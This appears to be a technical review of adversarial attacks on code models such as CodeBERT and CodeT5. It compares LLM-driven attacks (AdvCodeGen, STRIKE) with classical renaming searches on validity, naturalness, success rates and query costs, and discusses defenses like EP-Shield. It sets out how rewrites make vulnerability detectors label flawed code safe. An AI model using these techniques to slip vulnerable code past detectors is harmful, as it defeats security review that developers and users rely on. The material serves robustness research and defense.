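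These figures count tests instead of programs, so they can't be compared directly with Dristi and Dwyer's. A rewrite that fails one of its 20 tests has a 95% pass rate but isn't equivalent to the original program. Failed tests can also make a rewrite look worse than it is. In some cases, GPT-5.1 had only reworded an error message that a test expected word for word, so Peitek and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand.

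### AdvCodeGen's compile and test results

The compile and test rates that Jung and colleagues report for AdvCodeGen come from HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems, and not from the functions they attacked. Of its 164 C++ solutions, 160 compiled and passed in their original form. GPT-4o-mini then changed these in four successive steps, as it does in an attack:

| Steps applied | Compiled | Passed the tests |
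|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| 2 | 157 of 160 | 147 of 160 |
| 3 | 152 of 160 | 145 of 160 |
| 4 | 153 of 160 | 149 of 160 |

The four test results average 93.9%, but the paper gives an average of 91.88%. That figure matches both the average of the last three steps and the result for the second step alone. The paper's average for compiling, 97.19%, includes all four steps. The difference is small, and the most relevant figure is the 93.1% that passed after four steps, because the full attack uses four.

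More programs passed after the fourth step than after the third, which is odd if each step builds on the last. Jung and colleagues suggest that some changes compensate for others. GPT-4o-mini may also have repaired earlier mistakes while copying the code. That would be worrying in an attack on vulnerability detectors, because the model could also repair the vulnerability.

HumanEval-X is also easier than real software because its solutions are short and self-contained, while the functions in BigVul and Devign depend on types and other functions from large projects. *Refactoring with LLMs* (Chen Kuang Piao, Paul et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 53 real refactorings from two Java projects. Only 39% to 51% of its rewrites compiled, depending on the prompt style. The more capable DeepSeek-V3 did no better, at 38% to 47%.

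GPT-4o-mini's rewrites compiled no more often when the prompt named the change and gave rules for it (42%) than when it gave only the general goal (44%). The kind of change mattered much more. Splitting one variable into two compiled 97% of the time, while moving statements compiled 18% of the time and replacing a variable with its value never did. Some of these changes are harder than AdvCodeGen's, and the language is different, so the results don't give a compile rate for AdvCodeGen on real code, but they do suggest that 97% is too optimistic.

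### Three rules that can break a program

Some of the risk comes from AdvCodeGen's rules themselves. The paper gives a short example of each rule, and two of the examples are wrong for certain inputs.

The if-to-switch rule turns `if (C1) A1; else A2;` into a `switch` that runs `A1` when the condition equals 1 and `A2` otherwise. In C, however, an `if` treats every number except zero as true. Take a function that checks one bit of a set of flags:

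```c
if (flags & 4)
    allow();
else
    deny();
```

The rule would produce this:

```c
switch (flags & 4) {
    case 1: allow(); break;
    default: deny();
}
```

When the bit is set, `flags & 4` equals 4, so the original calls `allow()`, but the rewrite goes to `default` and calls `deny()`. The rule works for a comparison such as `values[i] > limit`, which always gives 0 or 1.

The switch-depth rule is the source of the faulty `switch` described earlier:

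```c
switch (x) { case 1: foo(); }            /* before */
switch (x) { case 0: ; case 1: foo(); }  /* after */
```

Both versions parse and compile. They differ only when `x` is 0, because the rewrite then falls through to `case 1` and calls `foo()`.

The for-to-while rule is correct in the paper's example but can fail on other loops. Here is another way to write the loop in `count_above`:

```c
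for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (values[i] <= limit)
        continue;
    count++;
}
```

Moving `i++` to the end of a `while` loop gives this:

```c
int i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (values[i] <= limit)
        continue;
    count++;
    i++;
}
```

In a `for` loop, `continue` still runs the `i++` before the next iteration, but in the `while` loop it skips the `i++`, so the program loops forever on the first number that isn't above the limit. A test in which every number is above the limit would still pass.

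GPT-4o-mini may avoid these mistakes because it generates each rewrite anew and can adapt a rule to the code. But its prompt includes an example of the rule, and it could copy an error from that example. Against CodeT5 on BigVul, the if-to-switch rule alone succeeded 79% of the time and the switch-depth rule 85%. Jung and colleagues don't report how many of those rewrites behaved like the originals.

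Their own review of failed rewrites found problems with two other rules. Renaming sometimes made a name ambiguous, and replacing a type with a supposedly equivalent one sometimes changed what the program did. One such replacement, `char` to `int8_t`, would turn a stored value of 200 into −56 on systems where `char` can't hold negative numbers.

### STRIKE's static checks and Juliet tests

Duan and colleagues check STRIKE's rewrites more thoroughly. Before a rewrite counts as a success, a program compares the final version with the original. For dead code and reordering, the program mostly rechecks the limits STRIKE already sets when making those changes. For renaming, it checks that the new name replaces the old one everywhere the old one applies and doesn't clash with another name.

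| Kind of change | Passed | Failed | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Control structures | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |
| Reordering | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Renaming | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |

STRIKE's success rates count only rewrites that pass the checks, but the checks look at the form of the code and can miss some errors. Adding `int first = values[0];` to the top of `count_above` would satisfy the rules for dead code, because the line only reads a value. If the array is empty, that read could crash the program, where the original would have returned zero. The checks on reordering have a similar weakness in C, since two pointers with different names can refer to the same memory.

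For vulnerability detection, Duan and colleagues also put each rewritten function back into its Juliet source file, compiled the program and ran it with the original inputs. A vulnerable program had to fail in the same way as before, for example with the same kind of memory error, and a safe program had to finish normally with the same output. This suits the purpose better than ordinary unit tests because it checks whether the flaw is still there.

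About 88% of the eligible cases gave a clear result. Among those, the figures for the three target models were:

| Target | Behavior preserved | Success rate, all rewrites | Success rate, valid rewrites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 98.61% | 98.82% | 97.57% |
| CodeGPT | 98.78% | 98.71% | 97.62% |
| CodeT5 | 98.39% | 97.83% | 96.35% |

Removing the invalid rewrites lowered STRIKE's success rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. If the results are right, very little of its success on this task came from invalid programs.

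The doubt about which dataset the experiments used matters more here, however. If the functions came from FFmpeg and QEMU, the execution tests would have been impossible, because those functions have no Juliet source files to go back into. The results also cover only one of STRIKE's three tasks. For clone detection and summarization, the evidence is the static checks, similarity scores and human ratings, none of which involves running the code.

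### How many successes could be invalid

STRIKE's Juliet tests measured success and validity on the same programs. For AdvCodeGen there are only separate estimates of the two, but these can still show how much validity might matter.

Let a be the attack success rate before checking validity, and let v be the share of all final rewrites that are valid, including those from failed attacks. If both describe the same inputs, the share of inputs with a successful and valid rewrite must lie in this range:

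max(0, a + v − 1) ≤ valid success rate ≤ min(a, v)

For example, suppose the attack succeeds on 51 of 100 functions, and 93 of the 100 rewrites are valid. The number of valid successes is then between 44, if all seven invalid rewrites are among the successes, and 51, if all seven are among the failed attacks.

AdvCodeGen's average success rate was about 51%. Combining it with two possible validity rates gives:

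| Assumed validity | Lowest valid success | If validity and success are unrelated | Highest valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93%, AdvCodeGen after four steps on HumanEval-X | 44% | 47% | 51% |
| 81%, GPT-4o in Dristi and Dwyer's study | 32% | 41% | 51% |

These ranges are only illustrative because the rates come from different data. The 51% is for C and C++ functions from BigVul and Devign, the 93% is for short C++ solutions, and the 81% is for a larger model refactoring Python. If validity on the attacked functions were as low as 44%, close to the compile rates in the Java study, the range would be 0% to 44%, which is nearly uninformative.

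The lower end of each range deserves some weight because AdvCodeGen keeps rewriting the function until the detector classifies it as safe. A rewrite that accidentally removes the flaw has a good chance of ending the search, so successful rewrites could be invalid more often than rewrites in general. STRIKE's Juliet tests didn't show this pattern, but nearly every attack in them succeeded, which left few failures for comparison.

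Even a valid success rate of 32% would be nearly double the 17% averaged by CODA, the best of the four older attacks in the AdvCodeGen paper. So if AdvCodeGen's validity on real functions is anywhere near 81%, the main uncertainty is the size of its advantage.

### Having the model write the rule instead

A language model can also write a transformation rule once and leave an ordinary program to apply it. Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms*, tried this with Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta:

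1. The model sees three pairs of programs, before and after a change, and describes the change in words. It can revise the description up to ten times.
2. It writes a short Python program that makes the same change to a syntax tree.
3. The researchers run that program on ten examples. If it gets one wrong, the model sees the error, explains what happened and tries again, up to 50 times.
4. They test the finished rule on new examples.

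Mistakes are easier to find and fix in a reusable rule than in separate rewrites of each function. For example, someone could correct a for-to-while rule to skip loops that contain `continue`, and the correction would apply to every later rewrite. A model that rewrites each function separately can repeat the same mistake. The rules in this study averaged 34 lines, so a person could read the whole rule instead of reviewing every rewritten program.

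Over 16 kinds of change, the rules had an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.60 when the model rewrote the code directly. Seven of the rules made no mistakes on the test examples. Precision here counts only rewrites that exactly match the expected program, so some of the direct rewrites counted as errors may still have worked. Such differences are a fault in a refactoring tool but could help an adversarial attack. The rules were less reliable for harder changes, such as turning a loop with a condition into a compact Python expression (0.73).

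Rules from a newer model still need checking. In *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs*, Allain, Blot and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to write rules in three specialized languages, each from a single example of a real edit. Between 68% and 100% of the rules ran, depending on the dataset and language, but they reproduced the intended edit only 12% to 68% of the time. Some rules were too broad and matched code they shouldn't have, while others worked only on the original example. Unlike Llama in the earlier study, GPT-5.4 had only one example and no chance to correct its errors. Many of the edits were also bug fixes, which are harder to generalize than swapping one kind of loop for another. Allain and colleagues recommend having a person review the rules and breaking complex changes into smaller ones.

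Human-written rules can also change what a program does. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) collected 39 C and C++ transformations from four publications that described them as semantics-preserving. They applied each transformation to functions from Devign and checked up to 20 of its results by hand. For 23 of the 39, they found cases where the program's behavior had changed. A program that applies a faulty rule will repeat the fault wherever the rule fits, so the safety of a fixed rule depends on how well it was checked.

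Some evidence suggests that restricting the model helps in practice. When Tian and colleagues tested altered JavaScript applications, the programs that AntiAgent altered with its fixed rules passed all their project tests, while those altered by the familiar-pattern attack, where a language model writes the inserted code, passed 68.52% of theirs.

Relying on hand-checked rules reduces variety, which was the main reason for using a language model in the first place. Hort and colleagues kept 16 transformations after a manual check. Only four of these applied to every function, and those four changed only spacing, comments and dead code. Some of the others applied to only three of the 2,732 functions in the test set. Together, the 16 still changed 49% of the predictions by two vulnerability detectors. Some of those changes corrected a wrong answer, so the 49% isn't an attack success rate, but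 it does suggest that researchers can find a good deal of fragility in these detectors with simple, hand-checked rules.

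## Whether the rewrites look like natural code

A rewrite can behave exactly like the original program and still be something no programmer would write. If a detector fails only when a variable has a name like `b5saeqw1`, its users have little reason to worry about how it handles ordinary code. Reviewers are also likely to notice such a name. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 21.7% of patches to Eclipse and Mozilla failed review because of bad names or broken coding conventions.

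Unnatural changes can distort robustness results. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked ten developers to rate how natural more than 1,000 changes to buggy Java programs were. The changes came from 18 kinds of transformation that are supposed to preserve behavior. The developers judged about 59% of them natural and 19% unnatural. When the researchers tested bug-fixing models on the changed programs, only 52.4% of the failures came from natural changes. Counting every change, rather than only the natural ones, therefore nearly doubled the number of failures. It also altered how the models compared with each other.

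Le-Cong and colleagues interviewed four senior developers, and three were unsure how to apply the word "natural" to a code change.

### What the measures reward

Researchers use several measures, and each one favors a different kind of rewrite:

| Measure | How it works | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | People score the rewrite, usually from 1 to 5 | Whatever the question asks about, such as sensible names |
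| Change count | A program counts the changed names, tokens or characters | Small edits |
| Embedding similarity | A code model turns both versions into vectors, and a program compares them | Staying close to the original |
| Perplexity | A language model predicts each token from the ones before it | Common, predictable code |
| Language-model rating | A language model scores the rewrite by written instructions | Code that fits the instructions and the model's own preferences |

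For vectors u and v, embedding similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For a program with N tokens, perplexity is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens.

A rewrite can do well on some of these measures and still look odd. Here `limit` has become `lemur`:

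```c
int count_above(int *values, int n, int lemur)
{
    int count = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        if (values[i] > lemur)
            count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

Renaming `limit` to `lemur` changes only 2 of the function's 51 tokens, but any programmer would find the new name odd. The rename takes three single-letter edits, while the much more sensible `cutoff` would take six, so `lemur` scores better on a measure based on edits.

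Embedding similarity can miss the problem too. If it were a simple average over tokens, the function would score 96% even if the two new tokens had nothing in common with the old ones. In practice, changing a token also affects the vectors of the tokens around it, but real scores fall in a similar range. In the 2023 comparison by Du and colleagues, the average similarity across five attacks was about 97%, even though two of them choose names at random.

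### How people rated ALERT

Yang and colleagues showed four programmers 100 short C functions, each paired with rewrites by ALERT, the original MHM, and the version of MHM limited to ALERT's names. The changed names were highlighted, but the programmers didn't know which attack had produced each rewrite. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the new names looked natural and kept the original meaning.

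ALERT's rewrites averaged 3.95 for naturalness, and those from MHM restricted to the same list of names averaged slightly lower. The original MHM averaged 1.86 according to the paper's results section, or 2.18 according to its introduction. The natural look therefore came mainly from the list of names rather than ALERT's search.

### Much lower scores from GPT-4

Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, had GPT-4 score more than 50,000 successful rewrites by four renaming attacks. GPT-4 considered whether each name suited its role in the program and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. The table gives the average scores, along with the share of low scores averaged over three target models and three tasks:

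| Attack | Average score out of 5 | Share scoring 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| BeamAttack | 2.33 | 75% |
| ALERT | 1.94 | 85% |
| WIR-Random | 1.18 | 99% |
| MHM | 1.16 | 99% |

The paper describes over 80% of the rewrites as detectable, which seems to refer to scores of 1 or 2. But GPT-4 was shown the original next to each rewrite, and the prompt labeled the second version as adversarial. A reviewer looking at new code has neither clue. GPT-4's low ratings of the new names are therefore weaker evidence of detectability than if it had flagged them without those clues.

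Six programmers scored rewrites from the same data and mostly agreed with GPT-4. For MHM, their scores matched GPT-4's exactly 86% of the time, but agreement was easy because nearly every rewrite deserved a 1. For ALERT, the scores matched exactly 49% of the time and were within one point 90% of the time.

With that much agreement, these programmers can't have given ALERT an average close to the 3.95 from Yang and colleagues' study. The samples may explain the difference. Mu and colleagues used Java code, while Yang and colleagues used short C functions on which all three of their attacks had succeeded. ALERT may have needed to change fewer names in those functions. The raters' instructions also differed, so each average depends on the study's design as well as the attack.

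Mu and colleagues also checked how closely other measures followed the human scores. Their own measure comes from a smaller model that they trained to imitate GPT-4's ratings. These are averages of three standard correlation coefficients:

| Measure | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Model trained on GPT-4's ratings | 0.68 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.44 |
| Character edits | −0.44 |
| Share of tokens changed | −0.30 |
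| Share of identifiers changed | −0.21 |
| Perplexity | −0.03 |

(A negative correlation is what one would hope for in the last four rows, since larger edits and higher perplexity should go with lower ratings.)

Perplexity was almost useless for judging whether the rewrites looked natural. One odd name has little effect on an average over a whole function, and some good code is hard to predict. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) reports a similar problem with predicting how easily people understand code. Earlier eye-tracking and brain-activity studies had linked high perplexity at a particular token to signs of confusion, but neither the overall perplexity of a snippet nor its highest peak was a reliable predictor.

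Comparing a program's predictability before and after the change works better. Le-Cong and colleagues did this with a language model, and their measure had an AUC of 0.7. It would therefore rank a natural change above an unnatural one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Correcting the names as a defense

If odd names mislead a target model, replacing them with better ones should restore the right answer. Mu and colleagues based a defense called EP-Shield on this idea. They trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open model, on GPT-4's ratings and on about 46,000 rewrites whose names GPT-4 had corrected. EP-Shield can flag low-scoring code and rename its identifiers before the code reaches the target model.

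These are the shares of attacks that each defense stopped when the target was CodeBERT:

| Task | Adversarial training | EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 89.32% | 98.81% |
| Vulnerability detection | 92.22% | 95.93% |
| Summarization | 74.74% | 91.08% |

The researchers removed rewrites that GPT-4 failed to correct, and the test examples appear to come from the rest, so EP-Shield's results may be somewhat too high. EP-Shield stopped fewer attacks (69% to 77%) on authorship attribution, a task it hadn't been trained on. Names are part of an author's style, so correcting them may also remove evidence of who wrote the code.

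False alarms would be a problem in practice. EP-Shield flagged 4% to 9% of ordinary code when the cutoff was a score of 1 or 2. If one function in 1,000 were adversarial, there would be roughly 40 to 95 false alarms for each real attack. Flagging scores of 4 as well would flag more than 60% of ordinary code.

EP-Shield changes only names, and Mu and colleagues tested it only on classical renaming attacks. It might weaken STRIKE, which depends heavily on renaming, but it wouldn't turn a `while` loop back into a `for` loop or remove dead code.

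### STRIKE's ratings and similarity scores

Duan and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using human raters, of a language-model attack with classical ones. Twelve programmers, each with more than five years of experience, rated 330 pairs of original and rewritten code from 1 to 5. They gave one score for naturalness in context and one for similarity to the original, without knowing which attack had produced each rewrite.

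STRIKE's naturalness scores were mostly near the top of the scale, and its similarity scores were comparable to those of ALERT and BeamAttack. CODA, which borrows code from other programs, scored lower on both naturalness and similarity. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.679, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper shows the ratings only in a chart, and each attack had just 30 pairs per task, so the evidence that STRIKE looks more natural than ALERT is weaker than the evidence that it looks more natural than CODA.

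The ratings also cover STRIKE's new names, which don't come from a language model. Separate ratings for rewrites with only structural changes would show what the language model contributes.

Embedding similarity gives STRIKE no clear advantage. These are the averages over three target models:

| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIKE | 96.80% | 97.38% | 97.16% |
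| BeamAttack | 98.36% | not tested | 98.39% |
| ALERT | 96.45% | 97.67% | 97.33% |
| ITGen | 95.54% | not tested | not tested |
| CODA | 94.05% | 93.40% | not tested |

Duan and colleagues tested BeamAttack, which only renames identifiers, on two tasks, and it scored higher than STRIKE on both. ALERT scored slightly higher than STRIKE on vulnerability detection and summarization. STRIKE scored lower in these comparisons even though it filters the language model's suggestions by embedding similarity. Replacing OpenChat-3.5 with GPT-5-nano changed the scores against CodeBERT and CodeGPT by less than 0.6 percentage points.

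High similarity doesn't guarantee that STRIKE's changes look sensible either. In the earlier search example, STRIKE added `int above = values[i] > limit;` to `count_above` and never used the variable. Its name suits the function, but a reviewer might ask why the line is there, and many compilers can warn about unused variables.

### Varied code and recognizable code

Jung and colleagues argue that a language model can produce more natural and diverse rewrites than fixed rules can. To support the claim about diversity, they compare GPT-4o-mini with an ordinary program that applies the same 19 rules. GPT-4o-mini's rewrites varied more in line and token counts.

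Those two differences were statistically significant, but the differences in the number of parameters and in cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function, were not. However, the Mann-Whitney test used for these comparisons mainly detects whether one group tends to have higher values than the other. A significant result could mean that GPT-4o-mini's rewrites were longer or shorter on average, without being more varied.

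More varied code isn't necessarily more natural, and some of AdvCodeGen's rules ask for code that few people would write. One multiplies both sides of a comparison by 2.0 and then by 0.5. Applied to `count_above`, it would give:

```c
if (values[i] * 2.0 * 0.5 > limit * 2.0 * 0.5)
    count++;
```

A language model can follow this rule perfectly and still produce something strange. Jung and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the rewrites.

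The CodeBERT-based classifier for spotting rewrites was right 81.61% of the time for rewrites that had fooled CodeBERT, and 83.91% for those that had fooled CodeT5 or UniXcoder. These percentages match 71 and 73 correct answers out of 87, so the test sets were probably small and the difference in accuracy is negligible.

The classifier may have recognized GPT-4o-mini's general style or the marks of particular rules, such as `if (1)`. Running it on the ordinary program's rewrites would help distinguish these explanations. A classifier can also recognize code that looks natural to a person, as detectors of AI-written code do, so the result doesn't show that a reviewer would notice anything wrong.

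### Could a language-model judge be biased?

Language models are cheap judges, but they might favor code written by other language models. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models whether Java and Python functions were correct and compared the answers with test results. On the Java functions, all eight underrated human-written code and overrated model-written code on average, which at first looks like this bias.

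The comparison is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems. All the human-written functions passed their tests, so a judge could only rate them correctly or too low. Many of the model-written functions failed, so a judge could also rate those too high. A judge that tossed a coin would reject about half of the human-written functions and overestimate the pass rate of any set in which fewer than half the functions worked. The study also measured only judgments of correctness, and a judge that is poor at finding bugs could still be good at noticing strange names.

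Outside code, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) similarly argues that earlier measurements of models' bias toward their own answers often mixed this bias with real differences in quality. A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better.

When models appear to favor their own code, much of that may be a preference for a certain style. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had models compare pairs of solutions without knowing who had written them. Only Claude Haiku clearly preferred its own code, and that preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and type annotations and standardized the formatting and local names. A judge like this could still favor a language model's rewrites if they had more comments than the classical ones.

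Judges can also disagree with developers for other reasons. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 LLM judges matched developers' choices between two pieces of AI-written code or two chat answers. The best judge in each setting matched them only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance, even after the researchers excluded cases where swapping the order of the options changed its answer. Mu and colleagues found much closer agreement, but they asked a narrower question about names, and many of the rewrites were obviously bad.

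None of these studies tested a judge on adversarial rewrites written by a language model. A fair test would have people and a judge score the same rewrites from STRIKE, AdvCodeGen and ALERT, with comments and formatting made uniform first. If the judge rated the language-model rewrites higher than people did, but didn't do the same for ALERT's rewrites, that would be good evidence of bias.

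## Success rates and query costs compared with classical search

Papers on language-model attacks report much higher success rates for these attacks than for classical searches, but some of the gap may come from differences in the detector, the functions tested and the number of attempts allowed, rather than from how the rewrites are written. The most direct comparisons are in the papers on AdvCodeGen and STRIKE.

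### AdvCodeGen and four classical attacks

Jung and colleagues ran AdvCodeGen, ALERT, CARROT, CODA and AACEGEN against the same six detectors. AACEGEN uses attention weights to find important tokens, then searches greedily through renamings and structural changes. These are the average success rates:

| Attack | BigVul | Devign | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCodeGen | 62.3% | 40.0% | 51.2% |
| CODA | 13.6% | 19.7% | 16.6% |
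| ALERT | 10.4% | 21.8% | 16.1% |
| AACEGEN | 10.1% | 20.1% | 15.1% |
| CARROT | 3.4% | 19.4% | 11.4% |

AdvCodeGen's lead is largest on BigVul. Against the five detectors other than GraphCodeBERT, it succeeded 66% to 82% of the time, while no classical attack got above 15%.

The order was reversed against GraphCodeBERT. On BigVul, ALERT succeeded 52% of the time, AACEGEN 37%, CODA 36% and AdvCodeGen 14%. Jung and colleagues credit data-flow information for GraphCodeBERT's resistance to structural changes, and suggest that it also makes the model more sensitive to names, which are all that ALERT changes. Their test of individual rules supports this, since a single renaming by GPT-4o-mini changed GraphCodeBERT's answer between 34% and 59% of the time, depending on the style of name. The full attack did worse than its renaming rule alone, probably because it picks rules at random and uses many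 of its steps on changes that have little effect on this detector.

ALERT also beat AdvCodeGen against GraphCodeBERT on Devign, by 40% to 36%. For CodeBERT on Devign, the paper gives AdvCodeGen's success rate as 29.15% in one table and 18.88% in another. The overall average of 51.18% is correct only with the lower figure, but CODA's 29.75% is higher than both. AdvCodeGen therefore had the highest success rate in nine of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset.

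### Matching attacks by tokens changed

Jung and colleagues gave AdvCodeGen four steps so that it would change as many tokens as the classical attacks change in 40 steps. This doesn't equalize the work of finding the changes, because a classical search may query the detector about dozens of names before it changes one variable.

The paper doesn't report query counts. AdvCodeGen probably uses far fewer target-model queries than ALERT, since it tests finished rewrites instead of trying one name after another. It also needs only the detector's label, while ALERT uses the probabilities. For both reasons, the comparison may understate AdvCodeGen's advantage.

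The limit of five candidates per token at each step probably also hurt the classical attacks. ALERT normally tries 30 names for each variable, and a greedy search limited to five will often miss a name that would have worked.

When a language model rewrote programs freely, with no stated aim and no search, the rewrites succeeded against the same detectors 34% of the time, about twice as often as the best classical attack. Either these detectors are unusually sensitive to a language model's style, or the classical attacks performed well below their best.

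### Why ALERT's results vary so much

Other papers' results for ALERT suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *HogVul*, present a newer attack that doesn't use a language model to write code, and they reran ALERT for comparison. The table shows ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection in four papers:

| Paper | Dataset | ALERT's success rate |
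|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (ALERT) | Devign | 53.62% |
| Jung and colleagues (AdvCodeGen) | Devign | 22.22% |
| Yang, He and colleagues (HogVul) | Devign | 78.35% |
| Duan and colleagues (STRIKE) | Juliet, according to the paper | 50.49% |
| Jung and colleagues (AdvCodeGen) | BigVul | 2.54% |
| Yang, He and colleagues (HogVul) | BigVul | 56.02% |

ALERT's success rate was originally 54% but only 3% in the AdvCodeGen paper, and the change of dataset explains some of that 51-point gap. ALERT did about 20 points worse on BigVul than on Devign in the AdvCodeGen paper, and about 22 points worse in the HogVul paper. The BigVul detectors are also far more accurate on ordinary code, so their predictions may be more confident and harder to change by renaming variables.

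The other 31 points are the difference between two experiments on Devign whose CodeBERT detectors had almost identical accuracy (63.76% and 63.78%), so this part of the gap must come from the set-up. The limit of five candidates is one likely cause. Jung and colleagues also removed near-duplicates and attacked only vulnerable functions, while Yang and colleagues attacked safe functions too.

The HogVul success rates may be too high for a different reason. The paper divides successful attacks by all attempts, and doesn't say whether it excludes functions the detector had already misclassified. Counting those mistakes as successes would raise ALERT's original success rate of 54% to about 70% on a detector with 64% accuracy. Jung and colleagues can't have counted these mistakes, because CodeBERT missed more than 4% of the vulnerable BigVul functions before any attack, and they reported a success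 rate below 3% for ALERT.

CODA's results vary in the same way. Against CodeBERT on Devign, its success rate was 30% in the AdvCodeGen paper and 83% in the HogVul paper. With differences this large, a success rate from one paper can't serve as a baseline for another. AdvCodeGen's lead is good evidence that it beats these four attacks under the conditions Jung and colleagues chose, but weak evidence of how much better it is than a classical attack at its most effective.

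### STRIKE and four classical attacks

Duan and colleagues ran the classical attacks with their recommended settings, which avoids one of the problems with the AdvCodeGen comparison. These are the average success rates against CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5:

| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIKE | 35.50% | 98.54% | 73.51% |
| CODA | 24.55% | 93.32% | not applicable |
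| ITGen | 20.65% | not tested | not tested |
| BeamAttack | 14.16% | not tested | 37.26% |
| ALERT | 17.85% | 63.10% | 48.44% |

The paper gives ALERT's average on vulnerability detection as 61.10%, but the three ALERT results it reports for that task average 63.10%. CODA needs a class label to choose its reference programs, so it can't attack a summarizer. The public versions of ITGen and BeamAttack don't support all the tasks.

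STRIKE had the highest success rate for every task and target, and its lead over the best classical attack was statistically significant in all nine cases. The comparison slightly disadvantaged STRIKE, because its rewrites had to pass validity checks to count as successes.

The vulnerability results are little help in judging the value of a language model, because the detectors were too easy to fool for the test to separate strong attacks from very strong ones. CODA, a classical attack from 2023, already succeeded 93% of the time, leaving at most 7 points for any other method to gain. The detectors were only about 64% accurate before the attack, and STRIKE could change their correct answers almost equally well in both directions. For CodeBERT, it made 99.23% of the vulnerable functions look safe and 98.50% of the safe functions look vulnerable.

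Results were similar for two newer targets, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, both small models trained on code. Against the Qwen model, which was 62% accurate, STRIKE succeeded 99.96% of the time and CODA 96.18%.

The lead on summarization is much larger, at 25 points over ALERT. But an attack counts as successful if the resulting summary scores zero on BLEU-4, and such a summary can still be correct. This may be common, because the target models' BLEU-4 scores averaged only about 19 to 20 out of 100 before the attack. The same criterion applied to every attack, so the ranking is informative, but the 73.51% success rate isn't the share of summaries that became wrong.

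Clone detection is the most useful of the three tests because the target models were over 96% accurate, success had a clear meaning, and no attack came close to 100%. STRIKE's success rate was 11 percentage points higher than CODA's and 15 points higher than that of ITGen, the best renaming attack.

### Did STRIKE win by using more queries?

STRIKE used fewer target-model queries than the classical attack in five of the eight comparisons:

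| Task | STRIKE used fewer queries than | STRIKE used more queries than |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | BeamAttack, ALERT | CODA, ITGen |
| Vulnerability detection | CODA | ALERT |
| Summarization | BeamAttack, ALERT | none |

In those five cases, extra queries can't explain STRIKE's higher success rate. Against the Qwen model, it used 806 queries per function, compared with CODA's 1,549. On clone detection, however, its two closest rivals used fewer queries, so some of STRIKE's lead there may come from making more queries.

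Duan and colleagues also describe one program from the clone-detection data that STRIKE attacked successfully with 152 queries, while the four classical attacks failed after 674 to 2,783 queries. They chose this example to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how the attacks usually perform.

### Counting the full cost

Target-model queries are only part of an attack's cost. A language-model attack also has to pay for its requests to the attacker model, and the size of each request depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. A simple formula for the total is

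cost = Q × q + R × r

where Q is the number of target-model queries, q is the price of one query, R is the number of attacker-model requests and r is the average price of one request. With times in place of prices, the same formula gives the running time of an attack that does one thing at a time.

Suppose a function has eight blocks: five simple statements and three control structures. In each pass, an attack that follows STRIKE's rules sends one request for each block the pass can change. The dead-code pass needs eight requests, the control-structure pass needs three and the reordering pass needs five, for a total of 16. At ten rewrites per request, the attacker model writes 160 candidates. Suppose the attack succeeds after testing only 60 versions of the function on the target.

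ALERT's greedy pass on the same function, which has ten variables that each occur four times, would take 40 queries to rank the variables and up to 300 to try 30 names for each.

The other figures in this example are also invented. A target query takes 0.01 seconds and costs 1 cent. An attacker request has 150 tokens of input and 800 of output, takes 5 seconds and costs 0.2 cents.

| | Language-model attack | Greedy renaming |
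|---|---|---|
| Target-model queries | 60 | 340 |
| Attacker-model requests | 16 | 0 |
| Tokens written by the attacker model | 12,800 | 0 |
| Time | 80.6 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Money | $0.63 | $3.40 |

The language-model attack makes 280 fewer target queries than greedy renaming, a reduction of 82%, but 16 more language-model requests. It takes over 20 times as long and costs less than a fifth as much, though it saves money here only because target queries are expensive. It is cheaper whenever a request costs less than 17.5 times as much as a target query. If researchers run the target on their own computer, as in most of these experiments, a query costs almost nothing and greedy renaming is cheaper.

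The amount of computation can also favor renaming. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. If the function has 400 tokens, the target is CodeBERT with 125 million parameters and the attacker model has seven billion, the language-model attack needs about 219 trillion operations and greedy renaming about 34 trillion. (ALERT also runs a pre-trained model to suggest names, which its query count leaves out, but a model of CodeBERT's size adds little.)

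STRIKE averaged fewer requests in its experiments, with 5.4 for clone detection, 3.7 for vulnerability detection and 4.2 for summarization. Many attacks probably ended before the later passes. The reported running times include these requests, and STRIKE was still the fastest method on summarization. ITGen and CODA were faster on clone detection, and ALERT was faster on vulnerability detection.

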